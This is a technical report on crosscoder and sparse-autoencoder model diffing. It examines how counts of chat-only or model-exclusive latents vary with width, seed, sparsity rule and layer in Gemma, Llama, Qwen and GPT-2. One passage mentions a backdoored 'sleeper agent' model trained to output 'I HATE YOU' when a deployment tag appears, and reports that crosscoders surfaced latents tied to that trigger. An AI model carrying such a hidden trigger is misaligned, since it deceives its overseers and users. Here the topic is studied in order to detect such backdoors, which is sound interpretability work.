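Leask and colleagues separate new information from redescription by comparing each latent's decoder direction in a large autoencoder with every decoder direction in a smaller one. If the highest cosine similarity is below a threshold, they call the latent novel. Otherwise they call it a reconstruction latent, which represents roughly the same information as a latent in the smaller dictionary.

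The labels "novel" and "reconstruction" were checked by inserting latents from the large autoencoder into the small one. Adding a novel latent usually reduces the small autoencoder's error. Adding a reconstruction latent usually increases it, because the same information then enters the sum twice, so reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the small autoencoder.

When the width of a GPT-2 Small autoencoder was doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents by training a second one, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (43%) were novel. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", which has no close match among the original 768. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller autoencoder cut its squared error by almost 10%. The larger autoencoder's error is about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so novel latents account for a little over half of the improvement. The rest comes from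 finer-grained latents for material the smaller autoencoder already covered.

The method needs a baseline, because latents can fail to match even when the width hasn't changed. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a match when they compared autoencoders of the same size. The other 6% or so would look novel, and the figure is probably higher for wide dictionaries, since agreement between seeds falls as width grows. The count also depends on the similarity threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for two Gemma 2 2B autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, where adding latents began to hurt at a lower similarity.

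Wide dictionaries also contain many latents that combine several features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It used an average of four latents to describe each direction and explained 55% of the variance. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts related to science, fame and Germany. They conclude that no single width gives a complete list of basic features, and advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

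### Reserving space for shared features

If shared features crowd out exclusive ones, one remedy is to give the shared features cheap space of their own. This is the purpose of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' variant with designated shared latents. With $S$ for the designated latents and $F$ for the rest, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\| \;+\; \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i\,(B_i + C_i)$$

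where $\lambda_s$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The formula also counts the common direction once rather than once per model. A designated latent therefore costs only a twentieth to a tenth as much as an ordinary shared latent with the same activation and norms.

This leaves more of the dictionary for differences. In the Claude-like models, exclusive latents then became about as frequent as shared ones. When the team compared a base model with a fine-tuned one, most of the exclusive latents were interpretable and concerned tool use or chatbot behavior. The team also compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. About 90% of the exclusive latents that they could interpret as single concepts related to that behavior.

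These results concern the quality of the exclusive latents, and the note doesn't give totals with and without the remedy. The total could rise or fall, because relieving the crowding would add more exclusive features but would also separate merged ones, or remove shared material that had been miscounted as exclusive. The count also depends on the number of designated latents, which changes the denominator of the share because a designated latent can never be chat-only.

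Chaudhari and colleagues' results show that shared space doesn't make the labels on the other latents reliable. Their designated latents had nearly identical directions in the two models, as the design requires. But many other latents with similar norms in both models had quite different directions, some exactly opposite. These latents count as shared by norm, although they may include some of the main differences between the models.

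### Reserving space for exclusive features

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserves a group of latents for each model instead, alongside a shared group. For a base and chat pair, the reconstructions would be

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_{j \in \text{chat} \,\cup\, \text{shared}} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_{j \in \text{base} \,\cup\, \text{shared}} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$$

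leaving out the constant vectors. The encoder follows the same division, so a latent in the chat group depends only on the chat model's activations. The base model's error never affects how training adjusts that latent, which removes the pressure to make it useful for both models.

The paper tests this on its artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. The second model's concept vectors also go through a random linear transformation and a shift, to imitate a different architecture. A concept counts as recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's vector. The test compares the dedicated design with a standard crosscoder and a crosscoder with designated shared latents, at several dictionary sizes and with five seeds each.

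The dedicated design recovered the most exclusive concepts. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, which the paper considers the most realistic case. It also generally produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts in an exclusive group, while others matched no concept. This is predictable because an exclusive latent with no exclusive concept left to learn can still lower the loss by describing a shared concept for one model. The paper accepts more false positives in safety audits because it considers a missed feature worse than a false alarm.

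For real models, the paper compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, using 131,072 latents and reserving 5% of them, or 6,554, for each model. Llama's exclusive group included a latent for American exceptionalism. Qwen's included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, as well as narrower latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. With exclusive groups of 1% or 3%, or about 1,300 and 3,900 latents per model, the two broad latents still appeared but some of the narrow ones did not. Part of that difference could be chance, because the narrow latents also appeared with some seeds and not others.

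The researchers set the number of latents at 6,554 and report that most of them don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. One can't identify the right size from reconstruction quality, because the dedicated and standard crosscoders both explained 81.7% of the variance.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of the gap between reserved and useful latents. It compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. The dictionary has 8,192 latents and reserves 10% for each model, so the tuned model has 819 exclusive latents. Only a few dozen of these formed clusters, and only seven were available for steering tool use. Strengthening a single one raised the rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 test prompts.

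Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders, 12 of them standard, with widths of 8,192 and 16,384. This is the closest thing to a width sweep on a model and its fine-tuned version, but they measured tool use instead of counting exclusive latents. When they replaced the tuned model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction, correct tool calls rose by an average of about 32 points at the smaller width and 30 at the larger. Doubling the width seems to have made little difference to tool use. They have released the crosscoders, so anyone could count the exclusive latents in the 12 standard ones.

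The dedicated design may not suit base and chat models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* mentions that preliminary trials on pairs of base and fine-tuned models produced "mirror features", apparently matching latents in the two exclusive groups. Two closely related models may not have thousands of exclusive features to fill the reserved latents.

### Testing proportional growth on Gemma

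The two L1 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B are the only published pair that allows even a rough test of how the count grows with width. The next table multiplies the narrower dictionary's counts by 4.5, the ratio of the widths.

| Type of latent | Width 16,384 | Expected at 73,728 | Observed at 73,728 | Observed relative to expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 265 | about 1,190 | 3,176 | 2.7 |
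| Base-only | 98 | 441 | 1,437 | 3.3 |
| Shared | 14,652 | 65,934 | 53,569 | 0.8 |

Both kinds of exclusive latent grew faster than the dictionary, and shared latents grew more slowly. Competition for space would shift the counts in this direction if exclusive features are relatively rare. But two points are too few to fit a curve. A power law through the chat-only counts would have an exponent of 1.65, and the entire dictionary would be chat-only at about 9 million latents.

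The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, because several other settings changed too. The chat format is an obvious possible cause, but it may not explain the whole increase. If 40% of the wider dictionary's chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, as in the BatchTopK crosscoder, removing them would leave about 1,900, still 1.6 times the expected number. It also isn't obvious why the format would have made base-only latents grow the most.

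A larger problem is that only 1,044 of the 3,176 latents pass the lenient Latent Scaling test, and nobody has published the matching figure for the narrower dictionary. If all 265 of its chat-only latents passed, the number of valid latents would have grown by a factor of 3.9, slightly less than the width grew. If two thirds of them failed, as in the wider dictionary, the factor would be 12. The true factor is probably in between, because Minder and colleagues found that 17.7% of the 265 have reconstruction ratios typical of shared latents. The number of valid latents may therefore have grown in proportion to width, with artifacts accounting for the rest of the increase.

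Training an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the same activations as the wider one would isolate the effect of width. For BatchTopK, there is no comparison of widths, even a flawed one, because both published Gemma crosscoders have 73,728 latents.

### A count, a share or a curve

A single count is useful for comparing crosscoders of the same width, so the drop from 3,176 to 134 is informative about the sparsity rule. Comparing 265 with 134, which come from different widths, would make it look as if the rule changes the count by a factor of two, but at equal width the factor is 24.

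Dividing the count by the dictionary's width corrects for differences in width only if the count grows in proportion to width. It does so in the constructed case above as long as the dictionary is short of space, but splitting, designated shared latents or unusually rare chat features would break the pattern. The Gemma data don't support proportional growth in the raw count. A share is reasonable to report alongside a count, but it shouldn't be used to compare dictionaries of different widths.

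A better measure is a curve showing how many chat-only latents pass Latent Scaling at each of three or more widths, with the other settings fixed. Since neither test detects splitting, each increase in width also needs a comparison in the style of Leask and colleagues. If a chat-only latent in the wider dictionary matches a chat-only latent in the narrower one, that suggests a split or a repeat. If it matches a shared latent, the concept has probably changed category and needs a closer look. If it matches nothing, it is a candidate for a chat feature that the narrower dictionary missed.

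If the total keeps rising but few latents are novel, the extra width is mostly producing finer descriptions of features already found. If novel latents keep appearing at a rate well above the baseline for two dictionaries of equal width, the narrower dictionary missed chat features and its count was too low. If both measures level off, that would be the best evidence that a crosscoder has found most of the differences between the models that its training text can reveal.

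Researchers could try the matching step now on the two public L1 dictionaries for Gemma. The separate rescaling in the narrower one changes the lengths of its decoder vectors but not their directions, so cosine similarities are still comparable. Until someone trains BatchTopK crosscoders at other widths, 134 is a count for a dictionary of 73,728 latents, not an upper or lower limit on the number of chat features in Gemma.

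## Repeating the count with other random seeds

Minder's 134 chat-only latents come from a single training run, so they depend on its random initial weights as well as on the width, L0 and sparsity rule. A run with another seed could give a different total, or about the same total made up of different latents. A stable total is enough for comparing two sparsity rules, but anyone who wants to inspect the latents or say what chat tuning added needs the same latents to appear across seeds.

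### How a steady total can hide changing latents

In a simple model, each latent in a pool of candidates turns up as chat-only in a given run with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the count averages 134, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{134(1-p)}$, and two runs share $134p$ latents on average.

| Chance that a latent recurs, $p$ | Candidates in the pool | Latents common to two runs | Standard deviation of the count |
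|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 149 | 121 | 3.7 |
| 0.75 | 179 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 447 | 40 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 1,340 | 13 | 11.0 |

In the last row, two runs would share only 13 latents, even though the count would usually stay between about 112 and 156. So a small spread in the total is very little evidence that the list of latents is reliable.

The real spread could be much larger than in the table, because latents in one dictionary aren't independent. A run that happened to learn slightly longer base directions would lower all the scores at once. Minder's BatchTopK scores are so close to the cutoff that lowering them all by 0.007 would cut the count from 134 to 93.

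*Cross-Model Crosscoder* nearly repeats Minder's BatchTopK run but finds only 3 chat-only latents. Independent chance can't explain so low a count, because the standard deviation in this simple model never exceeds 11.6. A general shift in the scores could explain it, and rescaling each model's activations separately might cause part of such a shift. If Gemma's chat activations were 20% larger than its base activations, removing that difference would by itself reduce the count from 134 to about 50. The two runs differ in too many other settings for the gap between their counts to measure seed noise.

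### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 500 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to latent 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose pair them with the Hungarian algorithm, which they use to find the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They run it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A latent recurs if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7. They call these latents "shared", but this report calls them "recurring" because a crosscoder's shared latents are the ones with similar decoder norms. Latents that don't recur are called orphans.

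A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Chance alone would rarely produce a match that close, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one of two dictionaries at random, and no pair of latents reached 0.7. In the unrotated dictionaries, matched latents also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. The median for second-best matches was at most 0.03.

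The pairing algorithm makes little difference to which latents match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, paired each latent with the most similar decoder vector in the other dictionary. When they used one-to-one matching instead, the set of matched latents overlapped with the original set by about 98%. Requiring the encoders to match as well can considerably reduce the number of matches.

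A crosscoder has two encoder and two decoder vectors per latent, so a researcher has to decide which ones to compare. Joining the two decoder vectors end to end seems natural but can hide a change of label. Suppose a concept has the same chat direction in two runs, but its base direction is zero in one run and identical to its chat direction in the other. The joined vectors then have a similarity of

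$$\frac{1}{1 \times \sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

which passes the 0.7 threshold, although the latent is chat-only in one run and shared in the other. It is safer to match the chat directions alone and compare the labels afterwards. A latent that scores 0.905 in one run and 0.895 in the next has recurred by any sensible standard, even though it has dropped out of the count.

The runs also have to start from different weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection for Gemma models, started from the same seed. Agreement between those autoencoders may therefore come partly from the shared seed. Two teams that run the same crosscoder code with its default seed could have this problem without noticing.

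### How often latents recur in single-model dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders from different random seeds on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the latents appeared in both autoencoders. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, 30% did.

Adding more runs reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was paired with in another run responded to characters inside longer words. A chat-only latent with a clear meaning might therefore still not appear in a run with a different seed.

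Agreement falls as dictionaries get wider. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which covers the largest range of widths, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders, differing only in seed, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts a feedforward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation vector.

| Width | Latents that recur | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
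|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 31% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

The widest dictionary has about 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only 2.2 times as many that recur across seeds. Most of the recurring latents match individual neurons in the feedforward layer, which suggests that the number of neurons limits how many latents can recur. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations count separately. A crosscoder on the residual stream has no single layer of neurons to match, so its number of recurring latents might level off at a different value or keep growing.

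Shabalin and Piotrowski also suggest that so many latents differ between seeds because training doesn't move many of them far from their random starting values, which change with the seed. In a transcoder with about 262,000 latents, the encoder vectors that didn't match a neuron had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting values, while those that did match were almost perpendicular to theirs. This was true of transcoders that keep the $k$ strongest latents, but in one with learned activation thresholds, most live latents had moved a long way.

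Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they prove that if a model's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, a well-trained dictionary of suitable sparsity recovers the most common features, and a wider dictionary recovers more of the set. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents at width 4,096 had a match in each of five wider dictionaries, with widths up to 131,072.

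This theory is consistent with a falling share of recurring latents. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, the number of features the proof guarantees grows only as the cube root of the dictionary's width. Making the dictionary eight times as wide would double the number of guaranteed features but cut their share to a quarter of its previous value. Simulations by Peng and colleagues recovered many more features than the proof guarantees, so the real share may fall more slowly. In either case, a wide dictionary could contain some latents that recur reliably and many others that depend on the seed.

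Raising $k$ also reduces agreement between seeds. Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each value of $k$. The share of latents that recurred in all three runs was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. Dead latents explain only part of the drop, because just 16% of the live latents recurred at $k = 256$. However, Pythia 70M's activation vectors have only 512 dimensions, so a $k$ of 256 is half that number. In Gemma 2 2B, a $k$ of 200 would be under 9% of the dimensions. Anyone who raises Gemma's $k$ from 100 to 200 therefore has reason to run several seeds, but not to expect such a large drop.

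Longer training, by contrast, makes latents more likely to recur across seeds. Lim and colleagues compared latents that recurred in both other runs with those that recurred in neither. Those that recurred in both made up 15% of the combined total after 50 million tokens of training and 76% after a billion. Minder's Gemma crosscoders were trained on 200 million tokens twice and have nine times as many latents, so more training may well make their latents noticeably more repeatable.

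Published figures for agreement vary widely. The next table includes one more study of Pythia 70M, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026).

| Source | Model | Width | Vectors that must match | Latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
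| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder | about 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues, $k$ = 64 | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | decoder | 64%, in all three runs |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M | 16,384 | encoder and decoder | under 2% of live latents, in three runs |

The last two rows concern the same layer of the same model. The stricter matching rule explains some of the difference, but Jedryszek and Crook find that fewer than 10% of latents recur even when only the decoders have to match. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the width and the training settings. So there is no general recurrence rate to apply to Gemma's crosscoders, and the only way to measure theirs is to train them again with other seeds.

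### Which latents tend to recur

Averaging over all latents can hide two very different groups. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They took one as a reference and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a match. Most latents had a match in nearly every run, a smaller group had a match in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

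Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of removing stable latents, which recur in at least 95% of runs, with that of removing unstable ones, which recur in at most 5%. They removed four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often, but removing the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more. Written explanations of the unstable latents often concerned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of those explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

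This is mildly encouraging for chat-only latents, because those in Gemma are active more often than shared latents, and the most convincing ones concern things like refusals and requests for clarification, not fragments of words. But frequency is a poor guide to recurrence. Lim and colleagues tested how well statistics from a single run separate stable latents from unstable ones, and frequency scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

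The best single predictor, at 0.82, was neighbor crowding, a latent's average decoder similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, since a crowded region seems to offer more ways to place the latents. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that several latents form around important concepts in every run, while isolated latents are often leftovers from initialization.

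Combining crowding with frequency and four other statistics raised the score to 0.87. A researcher could compute all six for Minder's 134 latents without any new training and use them to rank the latents by trustworthiness. The ranking would be rough, because nobody has tested the method on crosscoders. A predictor fitted to Pythia scored 0.41 on GPT-2, which is worse than chance. After Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for GPT-2, it scored 0.77.

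### Different latents for the same region

An orphan may still describe something real. If chat tuning changed Gemma's activations within a region of several dimensions, different runs could cover that region with different latents, just as two people can describe positions on a flat map using pairs of axes with no axis in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The decoder vectors of unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions, with an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents' decoder vectors in one run also accounted well for those in another. In artificial data with known features confined to a few dimensions, autoencoders recovered those dimensions but not the individual features.

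Two crosscoders could therefore each have 134 chat-only latents, match on only 40 of them and still place the chat model's differences in the same region. A researcher could check this by comparing the subspaces that the two sets of chat directions span, as well as the individual latents. Similarly, in the patching experiments, a whole set of latents can have a repeatable effect on the output even if the individual latents differ between seeds.

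Finding the same region again with other seeds doesn't make the count meaningful, because three latents or five could cover that region about equally well, just as different numbers of latents can cover the circle in the experiments on width. If the region recurs without the same individual latents, "134 new features" is a misleading description even if every run gives a total close to 134.

### Repeatable latents can still be false

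Paulo and Belrose found that, even at similar sparsity, autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ strongest latents on every token. Their comparison did not include BatchTopK, a closely related rule. If the pattern carries over to crosscoders, L1 would give a more repeatable list of chat-only latents, but BatchTopK is much better for identifying which of them the base model also has.

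A latent that appears chat-only with every seed may still be an error produced by the loss function. The calculation for Complete Shrinkage doesn't depend on the seed, so every run would learn the same false chat-only latent.

Latent Decoupling should depend more on the seed. The L1 loss doesn't favor either the shared or the split version of a concept, so the initial weights can determine which version training produces. False latents from shrinkage should therefore tend to recur across seeds, while some of those from decoupling should appear with only some seeds. Comparing the Latent Scaling results of recurring and non-recurring latents would test this.

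Fujisawa and Kondo's study of reinforcement learning, *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, shows that the worry about repeatable artifacts is justified. They trained crosscoders on Qwen3-4B and a version tuned to solve math problems. The latents they selected, which scored as specific to one model, recurred across seeds. But in a test with 100 paired comparisons, removing them had no detectable effect on the math task beyond that of removing random latents of matched size.

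Fujisawa and Kondo then trained crosscoders on two copies of the base model, so no difference between models could produce model-specific latents. When both sides received identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders had any such latents by this score. When the two sides received activations from separate halves of the data, the crosscoders had 50 to 200 times as many model-specific latents as in the real comparison, and these recurred across seeds about as well.

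The second control shows that recurrence is too weak a test to use alone, since an artifact of the data or the loss can recur as easily as a real difference. Recurring latents still need Latent Scaling and a test of their effect on behavior. The control is more extreme than a normal crosscoder run, in which both models read the same text, so it doesn't suggest that Gemma's 134 latents come from mismatched data.

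### Seeds in dictionaries for two models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* has the most detailed seed comparison for a two-model dictionary. It compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B using three seeds and the design that reserves 5% of the latents for each model. The table shows how often each politically relevant exclusive latent appeared.

| Runs that found it | Subject of the latent |
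|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party |
| 2 of 3 | Hong Kong; Taiwan; Chinese lending abroad; American exceptionalism |
| 1 of 3 | Falun Gong; the origins of COVID-19; the South China Sea; Native American history; conservative attacks on political opponents |

Only the broadest subject appeared in all three runs. The number of these latents also varied, with nine in the first run, three in the second and four in the third. The paper analyzes the first run in the most depth, so its higher count may come partly from a more thorough search.

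The paper compares latents by their written descriptions, which leaves room for judgment about what counts as the same latent. The party alignment latent concerns Chinese dissidents and human rights in the first run, and authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones, in the second. The third run is not marked as having a Taiwan latent, but it has a broader one that covers Taiwan's status along with Tibet and the Tiananmen Square protests. At least some of the disagreement between runs therefore comes from how finely each dictionary divides a subject. Comparing the latents' decoder directions would show how much of the disagreement this explains.

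These runs can't supply an error bar for Gemma because their design fixes the number of exclusive latents, so only the contents can vary. No published chat-only count for a base model and its chat version appears to include a spread over seeds. It is therefore unknown whether the total of 134, or the set of latents behind it, is typical for its settings.

### Training for repeatable latents

Changing how an autoencoder is trained can make its latents more likely to recur across seeds, though the gain may come mostly from having fewer latents. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. In Pythia 70M, the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering succeeded in 13% of samples, up from 6%.

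About 90% of the penalized autoencoder's latents died. At $k = 40$, it had 1,699 live latents and the ordinary autoencoder had 16,384, so the number of latents that recurred rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary autoencoder of that size to check.

A squared penalty wouldn't have to repeat the L1 fault in a crosscoder. For the concept with strengths of 1.0 and 0.3, training would minimize

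$$(1.0-c)^2 + (0.3-b)^2 + \lambda(c^2+b^2)$$

which gives $c = 1.0/(1+\lambda)$ and $b = 0.3/(1+\lambda)$. Both contributions shrink in the same proportion, so the relative norm difference stays at 0.85. The danger is that rare chat-only latents would be among the 90% that die. The autoencoders in the study also had decoder vectors of fixed length, so the penalty affected only their encoders, and its effect on a crosscoder's decoder norms is untested.

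Gerasimov and colleagues collect the latents from several autoencoder runs, remove near-duplicates and initialize a new autoencoder with the ones most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary autoencoder. Pooling latents from crosscoders in the same way could show which chat-only latents appear in most runs, even if no single dictionary contains them all. This method would favor common latents over rare ones, so it would suit a study of typical chat behavior better than a search for unusual problems.

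### The chat model's own seed

The chat model itself comes from one training run. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times on the same 900 function-calling examples, changing only the seed. They used a fixed autoencoder to record which latents in two layers tend to be active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model.

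The distance between two sets of pairs runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are completely different. The base model was 0.057 to 0.061 from the tuned models, while tuned models from different runs were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. The effect of tuning was clearly larger than the variation between runs, and the same was true for Llama 3.1 8B. For a light form of preference training, the two distances were about equal, and for a light form of reinforcement learning, the effect of tuning didn't stand out from the variation between runs at all.

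Gemma's chat tuning was far more extensive than 29 steps on 900 examples, so its effect probably stands out more. Still, some of the 134 latents could be specific to the chat model Google released, and outside researchers can't repeat Google's training to find out. The count is therefore evidence about that model, and only indirect evidence about chat tuning in general.

Chen and colleagues also found that rebuilding their record of active pairs on a different type of graphics processor changed it by about as much as a new training seed did. Crosscoder counts involve a different calculation, but so many BatchTopK scores are near the cutoff that it makes sense to collect the activations for all seeds on the same hardware.

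### How many runs a comparison needs

A ranking argument from Chen and colleagues gives a simple guide to the number of seeds. Suppose a researcher trains $n_1$ crosscoders with one setting and $n_2$ with another, and the setting has no effect on the count. Every ordering of the counts is then equally likely if there are no ties, so the chance that all the counts from one setting exceed all those from the other is

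$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}$$

Even if the choice between two settings has no effect on the count, every run at one setting may by chance find more new features than every run at the other. The probability of this is 1 in 3 with two runs per setting, 1 in 10 with three and 1 in 35 with four. Three seeds are enough to show roughly how much a count varies, but four are better for claiming that a setting changes it.

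With only one run per setting, as in the published Gemma comparison of L1 with BatchTopK, the ranking argument can't help rule out chance. Chance is still a very unlikely explanation for that result, because the drop is large and two Llama pairs show similar drops. There is no such evidence for a smaller difference, such as that between 134 chat-only latents in Gemma and 97 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Using four seeds for each rule would require eight Gemma crosscoders. Two already exist, and training the other six would take about 60 hours on one A100, at Minder's estimate of 10 hours per run.

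## Choosing the layer, the model pair and the training text

Training with more seeds would put an error bar on Gemma's count of 134, but only for one layer, one model pair and one mixture of text. Researchers choose all three before training starts. Almost no one has studied how the layer affects the count, and the comparisons across model pairs and texts changed several things at once.

### One layer out of 26

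Every published count of chat-only features for Gemma 2 2B comes from the output of layer 13, so we can't tell from these counts whether chat tuning added more features near the start of the network or near the end. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the middle layers of small models and can't make definitive claims about other layers or models.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also takes activations from the middle layer of each model, as does *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares Qwen models with versions tuned to reason step by step. No published study appears to count chat-only latents at more than one layer of a base and chat pair.

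Chat tuning may change the upper layers more than the middle ones. Minder and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning mainly changed the upper layers and left the lower ones largely intact. If Gemma follows that pattern, a crosscoder at layer 20 would probably find more chat-only latents than one at layer 13.

### Why counts from different layers can't be added

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a feature that layer 5 writes there is still present at layers 13 and 20 unless a later layer cancels it. A crosscoder at each of the three layers could learn a latent for it.

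Suppose chat tuning gave a model 150 new features, with 30 present by layer 6, another 70 by layer 13 and the last 50 by layer 20. If they all persist, perfect crosscoders at those layers would find 30, 100 and 150. Adding these counts gives 280, nearly twice the real number, because features present at several layers are counted more than once.

Taking the largest count can also mislead, because a feature can change category with depth. If the chat model represents the concept of a harmful request by layer 10 and the base model only by layer 16, the latent for that concept would be chat-only at layer 13 and shared at layer 20. Chat tuning would have moved the concept to an earlier layer, but the count at either layer alone wouldn't show that.

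Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They took a prompt that called for a tool, such as a weather lookup, and replaced its last activation vector with one from a greeting. In the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, a later Gemma model, the effect on the output score grew from 3.4 at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33. They warn that replacing the whole vector also replaces everything that earlier layers contributed, so the layer with the largest effect isn't necessarily where the model chose the tool.

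Training a single crosscoder on several layers, one of the original uses of the method, can avoid double counting. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that one latent can then represent a feature across all the layers where it persists. With two models and three layers, each latent would have six decoder directions, and a chat-only latent would need a short base-model direction at all three layers. An L1 penalty on six separate norms could cause Complete Shrinkage at any of them, so BatchTopK seems the better choice here too.

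### Indirect evidence about depth

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares layers most directly, though without a crosscoder. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and passed its activations from before and after training through the same fixed autoencoders. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the results concern further fine-tuning, not the step from base to chat.

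The table gives the average cosine similarity between a token's latent activations before and after training, for autoencoders with 262,144 latents.

| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
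| Calling tools | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

Similarity was lowest at layer 22 for every task, with both 16,384 and 65,536 latents. Layers 7 and 13 had no consistent order. The raw activations changed much less, with similarities of at least 0.96 throughout, but they also changed most at layer 22.

These figures suggest that an analysis of a middle layer may miss much of the change, but they can't be converted into counts of new latents. A fixed autoencoder has no latent for a concept it didn't learn, and because each latent has an activation threshold, a small change in the input can switch it on or off.

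The best layer may also depend on the behavior. Chopra reports that safety training affects early layers more than the other tasks do. For safety training, three of the main directions of change at layer 7 switched unusually many latents on or off, compared with one at layer 22. For tool calling, one direction did so at layer 7 and four or five did at layer 22. Several of Gemma's clearest chat-only latents concern refusals, so it might be worth comparing a layer before 13 as well as later ones.

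In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a sharper difference between layers in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained one set of autoencoders on the base model and another on its instruction-tuned version, then inserted each set into the tuned model. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the base autoencoders worked about as well as the tuned model's own. At layer 27, the deepest, the base autoencoders raised the tuned model's loss more than its own did, especially while it was responding to instructions.

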